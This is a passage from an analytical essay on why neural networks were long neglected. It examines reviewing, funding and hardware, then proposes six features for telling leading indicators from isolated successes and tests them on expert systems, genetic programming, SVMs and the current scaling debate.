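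Opinion also varied by region, although everyone had access to much the same literature. Around 1980, almost all the recent work on neural networks that LeCun could find in libraries was Japanese. Hinton told Mitchell that in Edinburgh in the 1970s nearly everyone thought neural networks were nonsense. His supervisor had worked on them but switched to symbolic AI around the time Hinton arrived, and spent five years trying to get him to switch too. In California, Hinton found psychologists who thought neural networks were worth considering. These differences suggest that local opinion mattered, but the groups also had different aims. The psychologists wanted a model of the mind, so they could value a network that would have been useless to an engineer.

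In *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), the sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières described the history of AI as a contest between symbolic AI and connectionism, the tradition that includes neural networks. They argued that symbolic researchers wanted a machine that applied rules people had written, while connectionists wanted one that found the rules from examples. This helps explain why researchers who designed features by hand could see no point in learned ones. It explains less about the switch from neural networks to SVMs in the late 1990s, because SVMs, which some of LeCun's own colleagues had developed, also learn from examples.

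### Titles, workshops and rejected papers

The only statistical evidence of prejudice at NIPS is a remark its organisers made in 2000, which Simard and colleagues reported in 2003 without giving figures. The organisers pointed out that the term "neural networks" in a title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while SVMs, Bayesian networks and variational methods (a way of approximating difficult probabilities) were positively correlated.

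Even a strong correlation would not prove that reviewers were unfair. Suppose they accept half of all strong papers and a tenth of all weak ones, whatever the method. If 60 per cent of SVM submissions and 30 per cent of neural network submissions are strong, the acceptance rates will be 34 and 22 per cent. The average paper on neural networks was plausibly weaker, since Prechelt's survey had found poor testing in the specialist journals and many able students had moved to newer methods. To detect prejudice against the words themselves, someone would have had to send reviewers the same paper under two titles.

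The account of the other episodes comes from LeCun, who told Mitchell that NIPS refused to hold the deep learning workshop that he, Hinton and Bengio proposed in 2007. They ran a "pirate" workshop instead, with Canadian money, and hundreds of people came. The attendance shows that the NIPS organisers misjudged the demand, but not why they refused. The main conference had accepted Bengio's paper on the limits of local kernels in 2005 and his group's paper on layer-wise training in 2006, so it was not closed to the subject.

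He also said that reviewers had rejected most papers on neural networks until about 2007 or 2008, when enough researchers had become interested that the papers reached people who understood them. If, hypothetically, 3 per cent of reviewers knew a method and each paper went to three reviewers at random, only 9 per cent of papers on that method would reach anyone who knew it. If 20 per cent knew it, 49 per cent would. Conferences try to match papers to experts, so the real figures would be higher, but a method with few supporters still depends more on reviewers who don't know it.

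The rejection that LeCun described in most detail came from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. In late 2011 his group submitted a paper on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a photograph by the kind of object it belonged to. He said the network matched or beat the best results on a set of a few thousand images and ran 50 times as fast as its nearest rival. All three reviews were extremely negative. By his account, the reviewers mostly did not believe that a method they had never heard of could work so well, though one objection was that the group should have designed the features by hand instead of learning them. He complained to the programme chair, and the paper later appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference.

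Reviewers are right to be suspicious of surprising claims. Suppose that one in ten unfamiliar methods really does beat the specialists on their own data, and that such a method reports a record nine times in ten. Suppose also that an inferior method reports one a tenth of the time, because of a programming mistake or careless testing. A reviewer who reads of a record should then believe it with probability

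(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

That justifies asking for the program, or for a test on another collection of images, but not rejecting the paper without finding a fault. The reviewers could also have started from a higher figure than one in ten, because the results on traffic signs and telephone speech were already public.

One rejection still proves little about a field. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran reviewing at NIPS that year, sent 166 submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Good papers on fashionable subjects must often have been rejected as well. LeCun exaggerated when he told Mitchell that nobody could get a paper that used neural networks into CVPR in 2012. That year's conference published the Lugano group's paper on its record results on six image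 datasets.

Supporters of neural networks could be reluctant too. Hinton told Mitchell that LeCun had realised a neural network could win the ImageNet contest and had tried to persuade his own students and postdocs to enter, but they all declined. They understood convolutional networks and believed in them, so prejudice is an unlikely explanation. They may have doubted that the prize was worth the work, or had other projects to finish.

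### Funding

Neural network research was short of money for much of this period, but the main groups never lost all their support. Bengio told Fortune in 2019 that funding had been difficult to get when he started, and that the Canadian government eventually provided some. NSERC, Canada's main public funder of science and engineering, says it supported Hinton's research from 1986 to 2017, including the whole time neural networks were out of fashion, from the mid-1990s to 2011. Reza Moridi, then Ontario's minister for research, told the province's legislature that Hinton had kept his government support when most people thought his ideas were crazy, according to the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve*.

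There is also a secondhand story that reviewers once refused Hinton a grant. It may well be true, since most scientists have had an application turned down. But one refusal would be weak evidence of how funders treated him, given that a national funder supported him for 31 years.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) took a more deliberate risk. Hinton joined it in 1987, when neural networks "were met with doubt that they would ever work", according to Do (2025) in *Reach 2025*. In 1992, as a CIFAR fellow, he defended them in *Scientific American*, predicting in a passage quoted by CIFAR (2024) that "sooner or later" many new applications would become feasible. He then directed CIFAR's programme on neural computation and perception from 2004 to 2013, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*. The institute reportedly spent about 10 million dollars on the programme over ten years,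 shared among groups in several cities.

The sum was too small to pay for much computing, and it probably helped most by bringing people together. It funded the unofficial workshop in 2007, which helped to create the reviewers the subject had lacked. A funder considering the whole field, not only the most likely winner, had good reason to support a few groups this way. But CIFAR's own account is a poor guide to how well it chooses programmes, because it dwells on the one that produced a Nobel laureate.

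### The hardware lottery

The computers of the time explain some of what looks like fashion. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, calls it a hardware lottery when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She warns that such lotteries can make good ideas look like failures, and neural networks are one of her main examples.

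Ordinary processors suited programs that make many decisions in sequence, such as decision trees, while neural networks were at a disadvantage until researchers could train them on graphics processors. A year after Google used 16,000 processor cores to train its network with a billion connections, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and colleagues trained one of similar size in a few days on three machines with graphics processors.

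People had seen the need for parallel computing long before. Jacobs (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, notes that Dean, now Google's chief scientist, wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks in parallel. But it took time for the right chip to reach the researchers who needed it. Hinton told Mitchell that a former student recommended graphics processors to him in about 2006. In 2009 he told an audience of about a thousand at NIPS to buy Nvidia's, which he said would make their programs about 30 times as fast. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company declined.

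If Hooker is right, a poor result may reflect the hardware as well as the method. Statlog's network took 77 hours to learn the letters badly, which was a fair measure of how useful the method was on a 1994 workstation. It was a much worse measure of the method itself, because another machine might have given another ranking. But nobody in 1994 could have corrected the ranking by reasoning alone, and supporters of any rival method could equally have claimed that some future chip would favour it. The argument gave a researcher in 1998 a reason to keep an open mind about neural networks, but no reason to use them. After 2009 it no longer excused ignoring them, since a thousand people had heard which chip to buy.

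### What LeCun and Mitchell made of it

In his 2026 interview with Mitchell, LeCun said that neural networks worked very well but their theory was unsatisfactory, so people moved to methods whose theory was easier. He called it "completely wrong methodologically" to work on something because one can understand it while dismissing an alternative that works better.

LeCun was right about anyone who dismissed convolutional networks for reading digits, where they scored better. His criticism does not apply to most users of SVMs, who worked with tables of measurements, because neural networks did not work better on that kind of data. Studying a method because it is easy to understand is also reasonable, and LeCun praised the theoretical insights that came from graphical models, including variational inference. The mistake was to reject other people's results because they lacked theory.

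Mitchell remembered that speakers in the 1990s made a point of calling their Bayesian methods "principled". They were praising the methods before anyone had seen the error rates. This is better evidence of fashion than the rejected papers are, because it does not depend on how good any particular paper was.

Most of these witnesses won the argument, and people who win tend to remember the resistance they met. LeCun also had a current reason to stress how communities get stuck. He told Mitchell that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, were now taking all the attention, and he runs a company pursuing a different approach. Mitchell is more independent, since he made his name with symbolic learning. In *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University (Mitchell, 2026), he said that the field had "kind of scoffed" at neural networks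 for several decades. He thought the approach that works best wins in the long run, but personalities and persuasion strongly influence what people work on in the meantime. In his experience, researchers always take longer than they need to accept a new approach, and senior researchers are the slowest because they have the most to lose.

The speed of the change in 2012 suggests that many opponents had been waiting for evidence they trusted. Hinton told Mitchell that vision researchers had dismissed digit reading as "not real vision", a fair objection while digits were the main success. After the ImageNet result, two of his most vigorous opponents, Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, said he had been right, and within about a year Zisserman's group was building better networks than Hinton's. Speech researchers had changed sooner. Hinton said the large industrial groups switched soon after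 his group's 2009 results, and he gave the size of their data sets as the reason the networks had worked. A cascade would also collapse quickly after a strong public result, so speed alone doesn't show whether opponents had been following others or weighing the evidence. But the opponents had named the test that would change their minds, and they accepted its result.

LeCun said that "no one is to blame" for the years of neglect, because science progresses by questioning everything and communities find it hard to question what they all believe. This is fair to a student who chose SVMs in 1999 because everyone she respected used them, but too generous to a reviewer who rejected a paper in 2011 because he had never heard of the method, since he could have asked someone who knew it.

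## Which features separate a leading indicator from an isolated success

A leading indicator is an early result that reliably precedes wide success of the same approach. An isolated success is a real result that does not extend to other tasks or larger scales. Both can have the same impressive error rate when published. The table lists six features that might tell them apart, each with a test that a researcher could have run in the 1990s.

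| Feature | Test |
|---|---|
| Cheaper input | The method's error falls as it gets more of something, such as compute, whose price has been falling for years |
| Widening advantage | On the same data, at three or more sizes, its lead over the best rival grows |
| One recipe | The same training procedure, with routine changes, matches specialised methods on at least three unlike tasks |
| Less hand-engineering | People design fewer stages for each task, and accuracy does not suffer |
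| Independent repetition | A group with no shared members gets a similar result |
| Paid use | Customers outside the developer's organisation buy it and keep using it |

### Forecasting a falling price

The first feature depends on prices as well as the method. In a 1981 profile that Liu quotes, Marvin Minsky recalled hoping that a big enough random network might learn to picture things in its head. He decided that the idea was either bad or needed thousands or millions of neurons, and that he couldn't afford to build such a machine. If price was the only obstacle, he needed to know how fast it would fall.

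Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six formulas forecast technological progress. They collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, then checked its forecasts against what happened next.

In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Of the formulas tested, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

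The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−at) and total production grows as e^(gt), then

cost ∝ production^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better, and when one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did too.

Cost records therefore can't easily show whether progress comes with time or with effort, which matters for a neglected method. If methods improve because people work on them, discounting neural networks slowed their progress and helped make the discounting look justified. But compute would have become cheaper anyway, because chip makers were improving graphics processors for games.

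Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The forecaster averages the changes over the last m years and extends that average τ years ahead. If K is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error is roughly

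K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks piling up and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the bracket is 1.2 for one year ahead and 30 for ten, so the typical error is five times as large at the longer range. In 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, the actual squared errors were about twice what this formula gives. The model fitted well once Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next.

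In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year over nearly four decades. At that rate, the cost falls about 150-fold in ten years, though their corrected formula gives about a two-in-three chance that the actual fall is between 50-fold and 470-fold. A part that is a thousand times too expensive would become affordable in about 14 years at the same rate. A researcher in the 1990s could have made a similar forecast, but with less certainty because the record was shorter.

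Farmer and Lafond's method works for technologies that are already improving steadily. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Nobody can be sure which group a young technology will join. The technologies that improved fastest were also the most erratic, and in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted.

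According to *The real cost of sequencing*, a long exponential trend such as Moore's law is the sum of many S-shaped curves, one for each innovation. An industry's costs can therefore keep falling after any one design stops improving. Cheaper compute gave neural networks a chance to improve, but it didn't guarantee that any given design would keep benefiting.

Farmer and Lafond also showed how to estimate the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. In their example, the price of solar panels falls by about 10 per cent a year, while a rival's price starts at a third of theirs and stays flat on average. Panels are expected to match the rival's price after ln 3 / 0.10 ≈ 11 years, when the probability that they are cheaper is one half. After 20 years it is still only about 78 per cent, even if the rival's price never changes.

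The same reasoning applies to error rates on handwritten digits. Between 1995 and 2003, the best network's error on MNIST fell from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent, or 6.8 per cent a year, and the best SVM's fell from 1.1 to 0.6 per cent, or 7.3 per cent a year. If both rates had continued, the SVM would have caught up after about 70 years. Two points per method are too few to estimate the shocks, and rounding alone could reverse the order of the two rates. Still, the rates were nearly equal, so the digit records were no evidence in 2003 that the networks' advantage was widening.

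### Neural networks on the six tests

In the next table, "yes" means public evidence met the test. "Partly" means the evidence came from one kind of task or from closely connected groups, and "untested" means no prominent study had made the comparison. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Feature | 1995 | 2003 | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
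| Cheaper input | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Widening advantage | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly |
| One recipe | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Less hand-engineering | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Independent repetition | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Paid use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bell Labs had shown by 1993 that a larger convolutional network improved when trained on more digits, but there was little similar evidence outside handwriting until the speech results of 2011. Companies were already selling character readers based on neural networks. Independent replication came more slowly. Simard's team at Microsoft confirmed the strength of convolutional networks in 2003, but Simard had come from Bell Labs. By 2007 Bengio's group in Montreal had replicated the layer-wise training that Hinton's group had introduced in Toronto.

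It was hard for any one person to see how broadly neural networks were succeeding. Leech and colleagues describe machine learning as still divided in 2012 into communities that each worked on one type of input, mostly with their own methods and conferences. A specialist in photographs might know that neural networks could read digits but hear nothing about their results on telephone speech. Someone following all of these subjects in 1995 would have found networks reading digits, detecting faces and scoring speech sounds, but with different designs and differently prepared data.

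Counting the stages that people design is one way to measure hand-engineering. Leech and colleagues list the steps that a language program typically applied to text before 2018, including splitting it into sentences and words, reducing words to their dictionary forms, dropping very common words, labelling parts of speech and analysing the grammar. People wrote many of these steps by hand or trained them separately, and one large network later replaced most of them.

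The digit networks of 1995 had replaced hand-designed features, but their builders still supplied a good deal of knowledge about images, through either the design or the training. LeCun told Mitchell about Simard's tangent prop, which trains a network to give the same answer when a digit is slightly shifted or rotated. It helped convolutional networks a little and ordinary networks a lot, because nothing in an ordinary network's design made it treat a shifted 7 as a 7. Since people still supplied knowledge to both kinds of network, the score stays at "partly" until 2011.

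Only one score in the table changes between 1995 and 2007, but four change in the next four years. A sceptic who applied these tests carefully would have had little reason to change their mind in 2003 but several by the end of 2011.

The missing feature was a widening advantage. Bell Labs could have tested for it fairly easily, at least on small problems, because it had the method and both kinds of classifier. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles published a good example in 2017. They trained a neural network and an older statistical system to translate English into Spanish, and scored both from 0 to 100 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

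| Words of training text | Neural network | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 386 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The network went from useless to slightly better than the older system, and then to clearly better. When Koehn and Knowles gave the older system much more Spanish text, its score rose to 30.4 and the network's lead shrank to 0.7, so the size of an advantage also depends on whether the competing system has all the data it can use.

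### Three methods that also had early successes

A feature is useful only if methods that later stalled lacked it. Three such methods make a small control group: expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect from experts; genetic programming, which combines and mutates the best programs in each generation to produce the next; and support vector machines (SVMs).

Expert systems had real achievements. In the 1970s Stanford's MYCIN recommended antibiotics, and in a blind evaluation outside specialists rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's own faculty. From 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to check and complete customers' computer orders, and credited it with saving millions of dollars a year. But expert systems mainly required the time of experts and of the engineers who questioned them, which was not getting cheaper, and XCON's engineers had to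 keep rewriting its rules as the products changed.

Genetic programming looked much more promising. John Koza of Stanford, its leading advocate, counted 36 results by 2003 that he considered competitive with human designers' work, including circuits that duplicated patented inventions. His group reported solving harder problems with each of five successive, roughly tenfold increases in computing. The group used much the same method for circuits, antennas and control systems.

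| Feature | Expert systems, 1985 | Genetic programming, 2003 | SVMs, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper input | No | Yes | Partly |
| Widening advantage | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| One recipe | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Less hand-engineering | No | Yes | Partly |
| Independent repetition | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Paid use | Yes | Little | Partly |

Anyone relying on paid use and independent repetition would have mistaken the successes of expert systems for leading indicators. Both features are good evidence that a result is real, but isolated successes are real too, so neither feature does much to distinguish them from leading indicators. The cheque readers were therefore strong evidence that the success of neural networks was real, and weaker evidence that networks would one day recognise photographs.

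SVMs worked well on text, images and genetic data, so anyone who judged methods by the breadth of their successes would have wrongly expected SVMs to keep their lead. They are a borderline control, because they did succeed widely for more than a decade before other methods overtook them. The compute they needed grew faster than the size of the data set, which would have been a warning to anyone who expected data sets to become a thousand times larger.

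Genetic programming is the hardest case for the six tests. In 2003 it scored higher than neural networks on cheaper input, breadth and hand-engineering, so a careful reader might have backed the wrong method. It is still useful in a niche, but it never became nearly as widely used as neural networks.

Examining how each method improves its solutions could have helped. Each trial in genetic programming gives only a score for how well a candidate program performed. Backpropagation computes a direction of improvement for every weight, and this takes roughly as much computation as a few runs of the network, whether it has a thousand weights or a million. So random changes become less likely to help as a program grows, while a network gets guidance in proportion to its size. This argument was available in 2003, but many people then believed that backpropagation would get stuck in poor solutions,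 which is the usual reason for preferring evolution.

Of the six features, only a widening advantage over rivals raised no false alarms, and that may be only because nobody had measured it in any of the three cases. Koza's results on harder problems showed that more compute helped genetic programming, but not that the same compute would have helped another method less. The control group is also very small, and anyone choosing features today already knows which method won.

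### Adding up the signs

Bayes' rule can combine several weak signs. It starts with the prior odds that a method will succeed widely. Each sign then multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign appears in methods that later succeed widely divided by how often it appears in those that do not.

A prior of 10 per cent is plausible for a promising new method. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* picked in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Of the 33 that were specific enough to score, only four, or 12 per cent, had passed 10 billion dollars in sales, mostly measured in 2015. Eight technologies not on the list had passed the same mark, including smartphones and cloud computing. The list included Bayesian machine learning but not neural networks.

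Sales are a crude measure, and a different forecaster or criterion gives a different base rate. For example, Funk mentions that judges counted more than 40 per cent of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 predictions as successful. Still, his result is a reminder that most things well-informed people find exciting do not become large.

Suppose, then, that a researcher in 2003 gives neural networks a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, of succeeding widely. There are three signs: errors that fall with cheaper compute, with a likelihood ratio of 3; independent repetition, with 2; and paid use, with 1.5. If they are independent,

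odds = (1/9) × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 1

so the probability is 50 per cent. All these ratios are invented, although the controls suggest that the last two should be small.

The signs were probably not independent, because in 2003 nearly all of them came from handwriting. If digits happened to suit neural networks unusually well, the same good fortune would have produced falling errors, successful repetition and paying customers. Suppose that each sign appears in 60 per cent of the methods that succeed widely, and in 20, 30 and 40 per cent respectively of those that do not. If the signs are independent within each group, all three appear together in

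0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 per cent of methods that succeed

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4 per cent of methods that do not

which gives the ratio of 9. Now suppose that some of the failures had one very favourable task, and that this raises the second figure to 5.4 per cent. The three signs together are then worth 21.6 / 5.4 = 4, and

odds = (1/9) × 4 = 4/9

or a probability of 31 per cent. That researcher should still have expected neural networks to fall short. But 31 per cent is far too high for a field to stop working on a method, and three times the starting figure.

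We can use the same calculation to estimate how much the test that nobody ran would have changed the probability. Suppose a lead over SVMs that widened with more data has a likelihood ratio of 5 and a lead that stayed the same has one of 0.5. A widening lead would have raised the probability from 31 per cent to 69 per cent, and a constant lead would have lowered it to 18 per cent. Few experiments of the time could have moved an open-minded researcher as much, and this one would have taken a few weeks of computing, at least on digits.

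### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Some writers have tried to reduce the whole list to one feature, the ability to use more compute. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew this conclusion from 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers tend to work as if their computers will never get faster, so they build human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first and then stops helping, and search and learning, the two general methods that can use almost any amount of compute, overtake those programs.

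His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers who had written human understanding into chess programs were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Something similar happened in Go about 20 years later. In the 1970s, hidden Markov models beat speech programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Deep learning later beat the hidden Markov systems with still more data and compute.

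Sutton's account explains the fate of expert systems well, since they were designed entirely around human knowledge. It is much less decisive as a guide to choosing between methods in 1998. His argument also favors hidden Markov models, which were competing with neural networks, and Koza could have claimed that genetic programming was a kind of search. Sutton gave no examples of methods that used enormous amounts of compute and still failed, so his history cannot show how often the rule misleads.

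The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week or so in *A Better Lesson*. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), he argued that every success of search and learning depended on human ingenuity in their design. Convolution is a good example of his point, because a person decided that a network should treat every position in an image alike. Sutton had mentioned convolution and certain built-in invariances, but only as the little that researchers kept after discarding everything else.

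The 2011 neural networks for traffic-sign recognition used far less human knowledge than their rivals. But they still gained more from shifted training images, an idea that people supplied, than from tripling the number of filters. "Less hand-engineering" therefore describes the winning methods better than "no hand-engineering", and it is the claim that a researcher could have checked.

Sutton was also optimistic about timing. He wrote that massively more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. But convolutional networks took 23 years, most of a career, to get from the first zip-code results to ImageNet.

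*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, uses the name for the idea that intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Branwen called the evidence for it the "blessings of scale", meaning that problems that seem to need clever new designs often disappear when a network and its training data become much larger.

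Branwen's main evidence was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that May. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen admitted that he had expected the gains to start shrinking by about 100 billion weights. Instead, performance kept improving at nearly the same rate. He compared this with Banko and Brill's experiments, where the ranking of methods changed as the amount of training text grew.

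He conceded that the hypothesis is hard to prove in advance. Even he, one of its most enthusiastic readers, was surprised by where the curve bent. He also noted that standard language tests gave little hint of GPT-3's most striking abilities, so anyone who looked only at those tests would have underrated it.

In a 2021 post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist accepted that the new models were a huge advance, but thought that most of it had already happened in the smallest of them, such as the smallest version of GPT-2. He thought larger models mostly did more reliably what small ones could already do. If so, the leading indicator was the new design, the transformer, more than size. Leech and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, that the number of weights matters more than the design, and that other designs can match the transformer when they are as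 large and have as much data.

Even a perfectly regular curve can be an expensive one. If the loss falls as compute to the power of 0.05, as Kaplan's group found in 2020, halving it takes

2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰

or about a million times as much compute. A small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability, so this figure doesn't settle how much scaling is good for. But it explains why Leech and colleagues expected the trend to end before long unless algorithms improved faster, because it relied on inputs that grew exponentially.

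### A test for the scaling dispute of 2026

People now disagree about whether scaling will keep improving language models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI systems get predictably better at practically every measurable mental skill as developers add compute and training tasks, and that this progress continues steadily while public opinion swings between excitement and disappointment. LeCun, who complained to Mitchell the same year that language models were crowding out other work, favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Each man runs a company whose success depends on his view being right.

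Language models easily pass most of the six tests. The same method works for translation, programming and answering questions, several companies have reproduced the results separately, and customers pay. Expert systems also had separate replications and paying customers, so those two features should not impress a sceptic much. Language models only partly pass the test of cheaper input, because compute keeps getting cheaper but the supply of good human writing grows slowly. Whether their advantage is widening is again untested, since nobody has trained a system of the kind LeCun wants on a comparable scale.

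The two sides are also making different claims, so each needs its own test. To test Amodei's, someone could choose a set of tasks now, keep them out of training, and record how much the error falls with each tenfold increase in total compute, including the compute a model uses while answering. If the improvement shrinks over two or three of these increases, scaling is becoming less effective.

To test LeCun's claim, a laboratory could train a language model and a rival design at three modest sizes, with equal compute, and compare how quickly each improves on tasks that both sides accept in advance, such as predicting what happens next in unfamiliar videos. LeCun would have good evidence if the rival started behind but improved faster with size. Even then, Amodei could be right that language models will go on improving, as SVMs did on handwritten digits between 1995 and 2003.
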